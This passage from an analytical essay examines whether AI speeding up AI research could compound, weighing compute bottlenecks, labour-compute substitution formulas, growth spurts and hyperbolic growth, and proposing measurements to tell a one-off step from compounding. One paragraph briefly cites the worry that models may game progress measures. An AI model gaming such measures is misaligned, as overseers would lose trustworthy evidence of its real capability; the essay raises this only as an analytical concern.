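Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12 that staff report. But the two tables contain values from 2 to 169, so reasonable-looking assumptions could have matched almost any staff answer. The calculation is more useful as a check on METR's conclusion, since a measured uplift of 2 could explain a doubled pace only if labour mattered far more than compute.

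METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers compute for *experiments* another likely driver of Anthropic's acceleration. With equal weights, labour and experiment compute together must account for the factor of 6.3. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, the uplift needed at the start would fall to about 3.1.

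### Whether compute for experiments sets a limit

An AI researcher with a good idea still needs chips to test it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

The formula used so far is fairly optimistic, because more labour always raises research effort, however scarce compute becomes. Economists often use other formulas, in which a shortage of one input limits how much the other can add. The table compares three cases that have the same amount of experiment compute and differ only in how easily labour can replace it.

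| Labour multiplied by | Effort, Cotra's formula | Effort, mild bottleneck | Effort, strong bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |

The bottleneck columns use (½*L*^*ρ* + ½*E*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* at −0.2 and −1. In the last column, effort can at most double, the same limit as in the task-share calculation when AI does half of a job instantly.

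Davidson argues that a doubled pace from extra labour already rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has heard from economists. The table supports this if AI caused the speed-up, since methods would have had to improve more than twice as fast. But he adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, which he has always found the most plausible version of the view. With ten times the labour, the first two columns are too close for anyone inside a company to tell apart, but they differ by a factor of three with a thousand times the labour. Researchers have tried to estimate from past data how well labour can replace compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

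The condition for compounding also becomes stricter if experiment compute stays fixed, because more efficient software then increases only labour. Under Cotra's formula, *a* × *r* must then exceed 1. With equal weights, *r* must exceed 2, which is within Eth and Davidson's range but twice Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. If that compute falls as fast as software improves, the condition is again that *r* is above 1. Researchers can also learn from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. And AI could design better experiments, catch bugs before they waste a run, and stop a run once its result is clear. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that their argument is weakest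 on scale, because useful experiments may have to grow along with the leading models. In that case more efficient training doesn't allow more experiments.

Training compute could be a limit as well. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods pay off mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

where *T* is training compute. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing until somebody buys more compute. A company could then automate its research completely and still have to wait for new chips.

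### Spurts, narrow gains and infinite growth

A loop that is strong enough today can weaken later. If AI speeds up only one of two equally costly parts of training, for example, efficiency improves quickly at first but can at most double. Some methods also have a low limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of training than with others, which would produce temporary "growth spurts".

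Compounding could also be limited to tasks with checkable answers. AI might keep getting better at optimising training code without improving much at work that is hard to grade. In a related point about forecasts of superintelligence in 2027, Tadepalli argues that evidence that AI speeds up AI research is not evidence that automated research would lead to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything.

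The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He argues that AI research has many checkable measures of general progress, such as pretraining loss or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and that methods developed for one task often work on others. The transformer, for example, began as a translation system. Some critics object that progress depends on data. Patel replies that better pretraining data has come mainly from better filtering and model-generated text, which is work that machine-learning researchers do and AI could take over. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, thinks the hard part is defining a measure that models can't game. The poor results on *TASTE* and in Epoch AI's trials suggest that choosing what to work on is also still a problem.

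Hyperbolic growth requires *r* to stay above 1, which is a much stronger claim than *r* being above 1 today. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad for the objection that sustained hyperbolic growth is "a strong assumption". Eth and Davidson agree that *r* must eventually fall to zero, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much, but they reply that the limit could be far away. They estimate that a human brain performs very roughly 10^24 operations from birth to productive adulthood, while the largest training runs of early 2025 used close to 10^26. If AI can learn as efficiently as people do, there was room for at least a hundredfold improvement.

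*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a condition that economic models tend to leave out. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Suppose each round takes a month, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16. Capability grows 1,024-fold in four months. If the pattern continues, growth is faster than exponential, but capability is still finite at every date. Training a new model currently takes weeks or months, so an acceleration could be real and dangerous without ever coming near the mathematical singularity.

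### Observations that would separate a step from a compounding rise

The most direct test is whether progress keeps accelerating when staff, experiment compute and training compute don't grow any faster. If AI's help raised the pace only once, Anthropic's AECI would keep rising in 2027 at about today's rate. If the gains compound, each half-year would bring more progress than the last. An unevenly stretched scale can make steady progress look like gradual acceleration, so the acceleration should also appear in other units, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed score.

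Uplift needs to be measured at the same time as the pace of progress. If uplift rises steeply while the pace holds steady, diminishing returns are offsetting AI's extra help. If the pace holds steady and uplift does not rise, either the speed-up had another cause or improvements are not getting much harder to find.

The return per ECI point would give an earlier warning. Companies could measure it by letting randomly chosen teams use a new model while others keep the old one. If the new model scored one point higher and those teams got 15% more research done, the loop would be at Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. Companies could also randomly vary teams' experiment compute to measure how far labour can replace it. An easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would expect from twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

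It also matters which parts of the training process AI improves. Gains mostly in code that has little room left to improve would suggest a brief spurt, while compounding would be more likely if the gains spread to network design, data and the choice of experiments. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what share of the technical advances in each part comes from AI.
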